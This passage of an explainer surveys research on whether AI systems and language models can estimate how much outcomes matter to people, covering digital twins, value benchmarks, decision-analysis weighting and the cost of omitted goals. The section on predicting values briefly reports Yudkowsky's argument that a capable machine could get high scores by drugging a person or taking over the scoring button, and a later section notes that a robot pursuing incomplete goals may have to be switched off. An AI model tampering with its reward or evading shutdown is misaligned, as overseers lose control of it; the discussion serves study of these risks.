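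*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response times to help a reward model adapt to new people from a few examples of their choices. It proves that choices alone aren't always enough to do this, and that adding response times solves this problem if people behave as the drift diffusion model predicts. The method assumes that several people with the same values answer each question.

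That assumption is important. With the units in that paper, the ratio is 2 for each of the nineteen diners and −1,000 for the allergic guest. The average of these ratios is about −48, which correctly counts against walnuts. But if we pool everyone's choices and times before dividing, the ratio is about +1.8, which again favors walnuts. To avoid this, we have to know which answers came from the guest, or at least from people like her.

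Her answer would also have to be impossibly fast. If the other diners averaged 2.3 seconds, the model predicts that she would take about 1 second for a loss of 5 points and a hundredth of a second for a loss of 500. Nobody can read a question in a hundredth of a second. Response times can therefore help measure moderate differences, but not the extreme ones that matter most to the caterer.

### What people's surroundings reveal

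A system may be able to infer what someone cares about from the state of her home, without seeing her choose anything. AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. We know not to knock it down, because someone must have put a lot of effort into building it.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It considers different weights that a person might give to things such as unbroken vases or apples in a basket. For each set of weights *w*, it calculates how likely she would be to leave the room in its present state *s*, counting every way she could have acted beforehand:

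$$P(s \mid w) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s} P(\text{history} \mid w)$$

It then chooses the weights that make the present state most likely. For example, if a vase is still intact in the middle of a room that someone has been walking through, she probably went around it on purpose.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated worlds where a robot takes over after a person called Alice. When the robot's only instruction was to go to a purple door, it avoided a vase in the way. In another world, it had no instructions, but it saw apples in a basket and picked more. Robots using methods that only discourage changing things also avoided the vase, but they didn't pick apples.

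The algorithm failed when the vase was far from any path Alice would have taken. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it. Without evidence either way, the algorithm gave the vase a weight near zero, as if it hardly mattered to her, and the robot broke it.

The algorithm can also be wrong about why something happened. In one world, Alice had used a battery to keep a toy train running. The algorithm inferred that she wanted the train to run and that she didn't want batteries, because either preference would explain why one battery was gone. The robot did the right thing there, but it might have thrown away batteries she was saving for a torch.

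The experiments assumed that the robot knew exactly how its world worked and which features might matter, assumptions that Shah and colleagues call unrealistic. In *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues let the system learn both, and it could then reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot.

Neither study tests whether the weights match how much a person cares. Shah and colleagues also had to set how much the robot's instructions should count relative to what it had inferred about Alice, and they tuned this number themselves. The robot could infer from the state of the room that Alice would rather keep her vase, but not how much longer she would wait at the purple door to save it.

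## How well do language models estimate how much things matter to people?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can often tell what people want, but few tests show whether they also know how much people want it. The results so far are mostly discouraging, although they come from models that stronger ones have since replaced.

Reward models learn only from which response people picked, while language models also learn from text in which people explain what they care about, complain, haggle and name prices. This text could help them estimate how much things matter to people. Someone who writes that she slept beside a bucket for three nights because of a leak reveals how much trouble she went to, as well as what she wanted. But people rarely write down what they would give up for something, and they often describe large and small problems in the same words, calling both a leak and a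 queue at the post office a nightmare.

A model can also predict how much something matters to a person but give it a different weight when it acts. It might correctly predict that the tenant would pay 400 dollars for an earlier repair and still advise her landlord to book the cheapest plumber for next month.

### Simulating one person

Researchers test predictions about individuals with *digital twins*, language models that receive a lot of information about a real person and then answer questions as that person would. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their background, personality, finances and reasoning, which took each person almost two and a half hours. The researchers held back each person's answers to 88 of the questions, gave a model the rest, and had it predict the missing answers. At least two weeks later, the participants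 answered the 88 questions again, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

For questions with numerical answers, Toubia and colleagues scored each prediction as

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\text{prediction} - \text{answer}|}{\text{range of possible answers}}$$

Twins built with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, scored 71.7 percent on average. People's second answers matched their first with an accuracy of 81.7 percent, and random guessing scored 59.2 percent. The twins therefore closed a little over half the gap between guessing and people's own consistency. Toubia and colleagues describe the twins as about 88 percent as accurate as the people themselves, but that ratio is less informative because random guessing already reaches 72 percent of the human figure.

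This measure can't separate direction from magnitude. Suppose someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 (strongly dislike) to 7 (strongly like). Predictions of 7 and 3 get the same score because both are off by two points, but 7 only overstates how much she likes the thing, while 3 implies that she dislikes it.

One question did depend on how people weigh one danger against another. It described a flu that kills 10 percent of those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents the flu but carries a 5 percent chance of death. About 45 percent of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4 percent of the twins did. Presumably everyone wanted to avoid both deaths, but those who refused may have minded a death from the vaccine much more than one from the flu, or doubted that they would catch the flu.

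### What five hundred answers add

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to share a news article or apply for a job. The twins, now built with the larger GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. The researchers also gave the model less of the personal information to find out how much it helped.

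| Source of the predictions | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 facts, such as age and income | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers made almost no difference to accuracy once the model had the 14 basic facts. They improved the correlation more, which measures how well the twins distinguished people who gave high answers from people who gave low ones. But even the highest correlation in the table is only about as strong as the one between height and intelligence.

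Peng and colleagues give an example of how a model can get better at ranking people without getting closer to their actual ratings. Two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their backgrounds predicts 3 for both, while their digital twins predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but the twins put the two people in the right order. A landlord deciding where to send his one free workman might need only the order, if he trusts the scale. He needs the level to set a surcharge that his tenant will accept.

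An earlier study by Park and colleagues had more encouraging results. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes, they built twins of 1,052 Americans from transcripts of two-hour interviews. The twins predicted participants' answers to a large social survey about 85 percent as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues also reported a much higher correlation, but Peng and colleagues point out that it was calculated across one person's answers to different questions, not across different people's answers to the same question.

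Comparing one person's answers with each other seems right for finding out which of a tenant's requests matters most to her. But a twin can do well on this comparison just by knowing what almost everyone wants, such as heating before fresh paint in the hallway. Comparing answers between people removes this advantage, and the twins in the later study did poorly on that comparison.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This can be reasonable, because when we know little about someone, we should guess close to the average. With a correlation of 0.2, the guesses with the smallest squared error would vary only a fifth as much as the real answers. But it is a serious problem if we use twins in place of a real crowd. A caterer who simulated twenty diners might get twenty mild opinions about walnuts and miss the guest who would lose 500 points.

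Newer models didn't solve these problems. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 at its least random setting did best overall, with a correlation of 0.232. They then trained an ordinary statistical model on up to 650 people's real answers to the question it had to predict. Even with those answers, which the twins never saw, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The 500 answers may contain little information about how someone will respond to an unrelated question. Records of what the tenant has paid for would be more relevant evidence.

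### When the twin knows more than the person

When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8 percent of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. Peng and colleagues also found in their own studies that twins had near-perfect knowledge and reasoned better than the people they represented.

They may therefore misjudge how much something matters to a person with false beliefs. If a guest wrongly thinks the worst walnuts can do is make her lips itch, a twin with accurate information about the risk will overestimate what she would give up to avoid them.

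Peng and colleagues also found that twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. The twins rated targeted advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy than real participants did. A system that relied on such predictions could correctly predict that a tenant dislikes having strangers in her flat but underestimate how much she dislikes it.

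*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that these accuracy figures are also limited because researchers can't tell from them how many real people they could safely stop asking. Similarly, even if the landlord knew that a twin was 75 percent accurate on average, he wouldn't know whether to trust it about the leak or phone the tenant.

### Patients who can't answer

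Relatives correctly predict about two thirds of patients' treatment choices. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed helping relatives with a language model trained on data from or about the patient. An older proposal by Rid and Wendler would have used only surveys of people with similar characteristics. Critics objected that this would not respect the patient's own reasons for wanting a treatment.

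The personalized version is still mostly an idea. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. The closest thing to a test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, in which Starke and colleagues used different machine-learning methods. They trained three models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One model used demographic facts, one used information a hospital would probably have, and one used richer information about each person's preferences.

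Earp and colleagues report that this prototype was correct up to 70.6 percent of the time, about as often as relatives are. Like the relatives' scores, this figure depends on how many patients want the same thing, and it counts every mistake equally. It is also little evidence of how well a language model would do.

Earp and colleagues suggest testing a language model the way researchers have tested relatives, ideally with some patients who are close to losing the ability to decide. They accept that a model's answer can change with the wording of the question, but note that people's answers can too.

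### Group averages and prices

Predicting how a group will react is a different task, because individual differences partly cancel out. Peng and colleagues cite work by Hewitt and colleagues (2024) and by Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) in which language models reproduced the direction of effects from experiments on people, though they cite the latter as also finding that the models overestimate the size of the effects. If a leaflet about damp and asthma raised what tenants offer for a repair by 20 dollars, a model with this bias might correctly predict a rise but put it at 60.

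Some of the models' successes may come from memory. People tend to stay with a preselected option, a tendency called the default effect. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known experiment but none in a new one. The model had probably learned the published result from its training text. A correct prediction about a famous experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict how people will behave in a new situation.

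Toubia and colleagues also included a test of willingness to pay. Participants decided whether to buy 40 products at randomly selected prices. The share who would buy at each price gives a demand curve:

$$D(p) = P(\text{willingness to pay} \ge p)$$

This share should never increase as the price *p* rises. Anyone who would pay 5 dollars for a lamp should also be willing to pay 3 dollars or take it for free.

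The participants' average demand curves were almost identical when they answered the questions a second time. The twins' curve sloped downward for prices above zero, as it should, but did not follow this pattern when the product was free. The model may have treated a price of zero as a sign that something was wrong with the product, although the researchers had chosen the price at random. Peng and colleagues note that it is hard to get language models to ignore such clues.

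Even a perfect average curve wouldn't show what any one person would pay. A shop doesn't need to know that to set its prices, but a landlord who wants to offer one tenant a faster repair does.

### Telling a value from a coincidence

A model that has seen someone's choices also has to work out the reasons for them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain her options, all of whom happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that understood what she valued would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that mistook the specialty for her reason would recommend only family doctors.

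Ashkinaze and colleagues built their test around such coincidences. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by the same user. In one case, the user always prefers an AI tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its users over one that corrects its past errors and works the same way for everyone. The researchers then swap the surface features, and the model has to predict whether the user will choose a tool that avoids harm but works the same way for everyone, or one that corrects its errors and adapts to its users.

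Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta predicted the choice that kept the value 30 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. GPT-4.1, the largest OpenAI model in the test, did so 24 percent of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with 40 percent. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones.

A little algebra shows what the test demands. Let *a* be how much more the user values avoiding harm than correcting errors, and *b* how much more she likes a tool that adapts than one that doesn't. If the two simply add up, then

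$$\text{her earlier choices show } a + b > 0, \quad \text{but the new choice depends on whether } a - b > 0$$

The new choice therefore depends on whether *a* is larger than *b*, which is a question of magnitude. No number of her earlier choices can show which is larger, because the value and the surface feature always appeared together. This may explain why the models did no better with 40 examples than with 5. They could rely only on what they had already learned about people, and their answers fit the assumption that *b* is usually larger.

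The score is hard to interpret because the user may care more about how a tool works than about which of two moral duties it puts first. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable. In a separate check, human participants predicted that choice 91 percent of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. Models also did well when they received similar information. So models could recognize and apply a value, but they rarely inferred from the choices alone that the value was what mattered.

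Prompting changed the results only a little. Telling models to go by the deeper value raised the average from 30 to 33 percent, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent, perhaps because they wrote more about the surface features. The newest model in the study dates from April 2025, so these figures may not describe current models.

### Predicting values and acting on them

Yudkowsky said in 2024 that he had never claimed a superintelligent machine would find human values hard to understand or predict. His thesis that human values are complex was about how much information we would have to put into the machine's goals. On this view, a model that perfectly predicted every tenant's trade-offs would not refute the thesis, because satisfying the tenants might not be among the model's goals.

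Some critics reply that good predictions would still make the problem easier. They argue that if we had a function that reliably scored outcomes by human values, we would only need to get an AI to care about that score. Yudkowsky doubts this step would be simple. If a person gives the score by pressing a button, for example, a capable machine might get high scores by drugging the person or taking over the button. The tests of prediction don't settle this dispute, because they don't show what a model would do with what it has learned.

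In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) came closer to studying conduct by testing whether models change their medical advice when patients say what they value. He gave four models a cancer case and a heart case, then added a statement from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more to her than length of life. Each model rated its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

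| Model | Average rating with no stated preference | Average change after a statement | Changes in the expected direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 75% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 100% |

Every model acknowledged the patient's values every time, but all except DeepSeek-R1 often failed to change their advice in the expected direction. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 and Claude differed by 1.5 points, more than any model's average change. The advice could therefore depend more on the choice of model than on what the patient said.

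Basu considers the changes modest, but we can't tell from his data how large they should have been. The statements gave the direction of each patient's preferences but little information about their strength. A patient who says that quality of life matters more than length of life might give up a month of life to avoid nausea, or might give up five years. The scale also limits the changes. Claude started at 2 in both cases, so it could become only one point more conservative, however strongly the patient felt. With only two cases and one answer to each question, some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

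Basu also tried several ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive. Its advice became slightly less responsive when it had to list the patient's values before answering, and slightly more responsive when it had to score each treatment on several criteria, as a decision analyst might. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

### Measuring a model's own trade-offs

We can also use a model's choices to estimate how much weight the model itself gives to different values, much as we would with a person. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses situations in which honesty conflicts with kindness. For example, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The model chooses from eight descriptions, such as "not amazing".

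Their method comes from research on polite speech by Yoon and colleagues. It gives each possible answer a total value:

$$U = w_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + w_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + w_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}$$

The first term measures how well the answer informs the listener, and the second measures how good it makes the cake seem to her. The third measures how clearly the answer shows the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The speaker chooses an answer according to the logit rule, so the frequency of each answer is evidence about the weights.

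To see how an answer reveals a weight, we can leave out the third term and invent some numbers. Suppose that "terrible" tells the baker for certain that her cake got one star. "Not amazing" leaves her thinking that there is a 22 percent chance of one star, and expecting two stars on average. In this method, informativeness is the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the truth, so "terrible" scores 0 and "not amazing" about −1.5. For kindness, they score 1 and 2, the number of stars she expects. If *w* is the weight on informing her and 1 − *w* the weight on kindness, the two answers are equally good when

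$$0\cdot w + 1\cdot(1-w) = -1.5\,w + 2\,(1-w)$$

which gives *w* = 0.4. A speaker who usually says "terrible" probably puts more weight than this on informing her, and one who usually says "not amazing" puts less. Other cakes and other answers can narrow the range.

Murthy and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini. Instructions to be informative, or to make the listener feel good, changed how much weight the models gave to each goal. The changes were in the expected direction but larger than those Yoon and colleagues had found when they gave people the same goals. Unlike Basu's study, this comparison has a human standard, but it concerns tact rather than medical treatment.

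The researchers asked some questions about what another speaker would say and others from the model's own point of view. Their main results average over both kinds of question, so they don't show whether a model attributes the same weights to people as it uses itself.

Murthy and colleagues also tracked the weights in smaller models during training on human or artificial feedback, and found that they changed most in the first quarter. The starting model seemed to affect the final weights more than the feedback data or the training method did. If this holds for larger models, developers who want different trade-offs may have to change more than the feedback they collect.

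*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compares models' moral judgements with people's in a case about allocating medical care. On a seven-point scale, models rated allocation based on patients' behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.61 versus 3.90) and assigned less fault (2.90 versus 4.84). Models chose at random between the patients in 82.6 percent of trials, while 67.6 percent of people gave the care to one particular patient. These are the models' own judgements, and a model that made them could still correctly predict that most people would choose differently.

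### Which predictions can we rely on?

Predictions of direction are most reliable when they depend on what almost everyone wants, or on the average effect of a change such as a higher price. They are less reliable on divisive subjects. For example, about 45 percent of Toubia and colleagues' participants supported more deportations, while 74 percent of the twins opposed them. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the correlations were also lower for politics, for questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, and for questions that asked people to evaluate something positively or negatively.

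The most promising results on how much things matter to people are the demand curves for prices above zero, which describe groups. A shop could use such a curve as a first guess and correct it with real sales. The evidence doesn't justify asking a model, instead of the person herself, what she would pay, accept or endure.

Neither the tests on patients' choices nor accuracy on surveys can show whether models predict what matters to people better than how much it matters. In a more useful test, researchers would give a model a tenant's messages and past choices and have it predict which repairs she wants and the most she would pay for each. They could compare those amounts with her own decisions at real prices and score the two kinds of error separately. They could then let the model choose repairs for her and check whether its choices are consistent with the amounts it predicted.

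## When is direction enough, and what can be done when it is not?

We can't rely on people or language models to judge how much something matters to someone else, but many decisions don't require it. Knowing what a person wants and doesn't want is enough if one option is better for her in every respect. If none is, a very rough idea of how much she cares is often enough. When we lack even that, asking her a simple question can help a great deal.

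### Options that are better in every respect

Suppose the host finds sunflower seeds in the cupboard, and everyone at the table likes them as much as walnuts. If he uses them instead, the allergic guest is safe and nobody loses anything, so he doesn't need to know how bad her reaction would have been or weigh her interests against the other guests'. Decision analysts say that one option *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

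Korhonen, Wallenius and colleagues (2021) distinguish win-win choices, in which people decide what to add to a basket of goods, from trade-off choices, in which they give up some goods to get more of others. Only trade-off choices require knowing how much each good matters. A better option can sometimes turn a trade-off into a win-win.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a bitter public dispute over which bullets the Denver police should use. In 1974, the police wanted a new bullet that would be better at stopping a person from firing back. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said it would cause far worse injuries. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on each goal. They found one that was better at stopping people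 than the bullet in use and less likely to cause serious injury. Both sides could prefer it to the old bullet without agreeing on how much extra injury greater stopping power would justify, and the city adopted it.

Dominance is only as reliable as our list of what matters. If the host hasn't considered that another guest is allergic to sunflower seeds, the swap looks better in every respect but is worse for that guest.

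### Which side of a threshold?

Ruling out dominated options rarely leaves just one. In Denver, eight bullets remained, and the policymakers couldn't agree on how much each goal should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the goals equally.

McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, shows that the policymakers had to agree on very little. Only three of the 80 bullets could be the best choice, whatever weights were given to the two goals of stopping power and a low risk of death. If stopping power gets less than a third of the total weight, the least deadly bullet wins. If it gets more than 54 percent, the bullet with the most stopping power wins, and between these figures a compromise bullet is best. Two people who would give stopping power 60 percent and 90 percent of the weight disagree a great deal about how much it matters, but they would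 choose the same bullet.

The host can use a threshold too. Suppose he has no sunflower seeds, and replacing the dish would take 30 points of effort, measured on the same scale as the guest's losses. He thinks that serving it has a 95 percent chance of making her lips itch, a loss of 10 points, and a 5 percent chance of causing a severe reaction, a loss of 25,000. He is very unsure of the 25,000, so he works out how large the loss has to be to justify replacing the dish. The itching adds 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 points to the expected loss from serving it, so replacing it is better if the severe reaction adds more than 30 − 9.5 = 20.5. That happens if the loss from a severe reaction is more than 20.5/0.05 = 410 points. The host could have overestimated that loss by a factor of 60 and still be right to replace the dish.

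A rough estimate helps only if it puts the magnitude clearly on one side of the threshold. A landlord who thinks his tenant would pay between $100 and $400 for an earlier repair still doesn't know whether she would accept a $150 surcharge.

### Why equal weights often predict well

Sometimes we know that several things matter but not how much each one does. The simplest solution is to weight them equally, and Dawes shows that this works surprisingly well for prediction. In the studies he reviews, people predicted outcomes such as students' grades from test scores, earlier grades and other information. He compares their predictions with those of two formulas that add up the same information, one using weights fitted to past cases and the other using equal weights. The table shows how closely each set of predictions correlated with the actual outcomes.

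| What they predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

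Equal weights predicted better than the judges every time, and usually better than the fitted weights. Fitted weights are unreliable in small samples because they partly reflect chance. Dawes reports that they predict new cases better than equal weights only when there are at least 15 or 20 cases per item.

Formulas with random weights did about as well as formulas that imitated the judges, as long as each item counted in the right direction. Dawes concludes that people are good at picking out what matters and knowing in which direction it counts, but bad at combining the information. On this evidence, knowing only the direction of each item can be enough for a fairly good prediction.

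Different weights tend to produce similar totals. Suppose we measure two unrelated quantities, *X* and *Y*, on the same scale. Then *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80, although *Y* counts twice as much as *X* in the first formula and half as much in the second.

Equal weights still involve an assumption about magnitude. Dawes points out that exam scores and grade averages must be put on a common scale before it makes sense to add them. He scales each by how much it varies, which determines how many exam points count as much as one grade point. A caterer who weighted guests' wishes this way would give a deadly allergy the same weight as a dislike of celery if both were equally common.

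### Why equal weights do worse when options trade off

Choosing is different from predicting. Any sensible weights will favor an applicant with high grades and test scores over one with low grades and test scores. The weights matter when one applicant has better grades and the other has better test scores.

McClelland works out how much this harms equal weights. Suppose a person's true weights on two attributes are *w* and 1 − *w*, and the attributes have a correlation of *r* across the options. The correlation between her own evaluations and equally weighted ones is then

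$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2-4(1-r)\,w(1-w)}}$$

If her weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the attributes are unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of evaluations is 0.86. But once we remove the dominated options, the remaining ones tend to be good on one attribute and bad on the other. For a moderate trade-off, McClelland estimates that the correlation between the attributes is about −0.93, which lowers the correlation between the evaluations to 0.30. *Correlation, Conflict, and Choice* (1993) predicted that people would pay more attention to trade-offs in such cases, as they should.

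Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, give the example of someone choosing among eight cars scored on four attributes. Four of the eight are dominated by another car, which leaves her four to choose from. If her true weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the best car is worth 78.7 points to her. If she used equal weights, she would choose a different car, worth 65.1 points to her, or 17.3 percent less.

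We can avoid most of these losses if we know which attributes matter more than others. Stillwell and Edwards describe a simulation with 1,000 options, of which 100 were undominated. For those 100, evaluations with equal weights correlated 0.51 with the true ones, and evaluations with wrong weights in the right order correlated 0.96. McClelland reports a similar result from *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement* (1976), which used an automobile club's ratings of 24 cars. Using equal weights lost 13 percent of the value of the best car, while using weights based only on how the club ranked its 11 attributes led to the same car as the club's own weights.

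A landlord could therefore do fairly well by asking his tenant to rank her requests. But common ways of turning a ranking into weights assume that the differences are moderate. The standard method makes the first of five attributes only five times as important as the last. That would be a serious mistake for the host, who thinks a severe reaction would be 2,500 times as bad as itchy lips.

### A hundred hours and two repairs

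How much a wrong weight costs also depends on whether we can have some of everything. Suppose the landlord has 100 hours of a workman's time to divide between the roof and the wiring, and their true weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If each extra hour on a job does less good than the one before, we could represent the total value as

$$V = 0.8\,\ln h_{\text{roof}} + 0.2\,\ln h_{\text{wiring}}$$

where *h* is the number of hours. The best division is then 80 hours on the roof and 20 on the wiring. If the landlord uses other weights, *ŵ*, he wastes the following share of the hours:

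$$1 - \exp\!\Big(-\sum_i w_i \ln\frac{w_i}{\hat w_i}\Big)$$

With equal weights, he spends 50 hours on each job and wastes about 18 percent of his time. Someone who knew the true weights could have done as much good in about 82 hours.

Now suppose each hour on a job does as much good as the one before, so the value is 0.8 times the hours on the roof plus 0.2 times the hours on the wiring. The landlord should then spend all his time on the roof, which gives a value of 80.

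| Weights he uses (roof, wiring) | Hours wasted if returns diminish | Value if every hour does equal good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0% | 80 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 9% | 80 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 18% | 20 to 80 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 56% | 20 |
| 1, 0 | 100% | 80 |

If every hour does equal good, only the order of the weights matters. Any weights that put the roof first lead to the best result, and reversed weights lead to the worst. Equal weights don't help him, because they make every division look equally good.

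With diminishing returns, moderate errors in the weights do little harm, but giving the wiring no weight is disastrous. The wiring then gets no hours, and because the logarithm approaches minus infinity as the hours approach zero, no amount of work on the roof can make up for it. Real wiring can't be infinitely bad, but it can start a fire that destroys the whole building, including the roof.

### Leaving something out

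An AI system effectively gives no weight to anything missing from its goals. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse what happens when a person cares about many features of the world but can describe only some of them to a robot. Resources are limited, so the robot can't keep improving one feature without taking something from another. They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every feature the person left out will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it a little further to improve a feature the person mentioned.

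The result may be harmless, as when the landlord ignores the wiring and every hour does equal good. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can grow without limit under two conditions. First, changing the world in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable, as tends to happen when returns diminish. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough.

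In one example, the designers of a website care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. They tell a recommendation system to pursue only revenue and engagement. The total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. Whichever two goals they choose, they end up worse off than when they started.

This bears on the debate about whether human values are fragile. Leaving consciousness out of an otherwise complete description of them, as in Yudkowsky's example, is like giving the wiring no hours. Small errors in the weights need not be as bad. If returns diminish, a system that valued consciousness somewhat too little would still provide a good deal of it. But if value is linear, a small error that reverses the order of two goods could lead the system to put all its resources into the wrong one.

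Fragility also depends on how a system pursues its goals. A single omission from those goals may be fatal if the system can push them to an extreme before anyone reacts, but people have a chance to notice what is missing if the system changes things slowly and they can stop it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is for the robot to leave unchanged everything the person didn't mention. Any gain in what she did mention is then a real gain, but it is hard to build a robot that avoids affecting many things nobody has told it about.

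The other remedy is for the person to keep updating the robot's goals, each time including the features she cares about most at that moment. The paper measures how much she cares by a feature's *sensitivity*, which is the value of a little more of the feature divided by the resources it takes. In the landlord's case with diminishing returns, the sensitivities are 0.8/*h* for the roof and 0.2/*h* for the wiring, where *h* is the hours spent on that job. With 50 hours on each job, they are 0.016 and 0.004, so he should move hours to the roof. With 99 hours on the roof and one on the wiring, they are about 0.008 and 0.2, so the wiring is more urgent even though its weight is a quarter as large. The sensitivities are equal when he spends 80 hours on the roof and 20 on the wiring.

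The landlord could therefore find the best division without ever learning the weights. He could start with 50 hours on each job, ask the tenants which one needs the next hour more, move an hour to it, and repeat this until they no longer want an hour moved. From each answer he learns only which job matters more at that point. But he has to check often enough, and the workman mustn't waste anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a robot might sacrifice a great deal of one thing for a tiny gain in another, the person can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off immediately.

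### What a question is worth

The host decided to replace the dish because serving it has an expected cost of 9.5 + 0.05 × 25,000 = 1,259.5 points, while replacing it costs only 30. This is the right decision if he has to guess, but 95 percent of the time he will spend 30 points to save the guest 10. Suppose he could ask her how bad her reaction would be, at a cost of 1 point, and she would know and tell him the truth. He would then serve the dish if the reaction would be mild and replace it if it would be severe, for an expected loss of

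$$1 + 0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 30 = 12$$

The question cuts his expected loss from 30 points to 12.

He doesn't need an accurate estimate of the risk to know that he should ask. Given these numbers, asking is better than serving or replacing the dish without asking whenever the chance of a severe reaction is between about 1 in 25,000 and 95 percent. But he does have to suspect that walnuts might do her serious harm. If he were certain that they would do her only 10 points of harm, he would serve the dish without asking.

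*Differential attention to attributes in utility-theoretic choice models* similarly argues that the benefit of looking more closely at an attribute depends on how much we expect to lose by choosing badly if we ignore it. So the host should ask about the allergy before he asks which napkins the guest likes, even if he is much less sure about the napkins.

He also doesn't need to ask for an amount, only whether the walnuts would leave her more than 30 points worse off. That is much easier for her to judge than whether the loss would be 10,000 or 25,000 points.

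### When the answers mislead

This calculation assumes that the guest answers truthfully, but polite guests often play down what they need. The host's expected loss rises by about 12.5 points for each percentage point of probability that a guest with a severe allergy will say "don't worry about me". If that probability is more than about 1 in 70, he does better to replace the dish without asking than to ask and trust her answer. If she exaggerates a mild allergy, he loses only 20 points by replacing the dish unnecessarily. He should therefore be quicker to believe that the walnuts are dangerous than that they are safe. She may also be honest but wrong, since earlier mild reactions don't rule out a severe one.

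People asked about amounts may also make up their answers on the spot. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, study one form of this in a standard method for measuring people's weights. *Anchoring* means an answer stays too close to a number the person has just seen or considered. For example, a tenant who hears "Would you pay 400 dollars?" may name a higher price than she would have otherwise.

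Rough answers can still be useful. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulates decisions based on people's judgments of how many times as important one attribute is as another, and compares them with decisions based only on a ranking of the attributes. Even with random errors, the ratio judgments generally led to decisions at least as good as the rankings did. Anchoring could do more damage than random errors because it can push many answers in the same direction.

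People may also refuse to answer, or not take the question seriously. Stanford HAI's *Is This a Deer I See?* (2022) describes an AI system that asked some 236,000 people on social media questions about photos over eight months. "What type of animal is that?" might get a sarcastic reply or none at all. "Is that a dog I see?" was more likely to get a useful correction, such as "No, that's a deer". The system learned which questions people would answer, and more than doubled its ability to recognize new things in the photos. But such a question is easy to answer because it suggests an answer, and if the question is about an amount, the suggested figure can anchor the reply.

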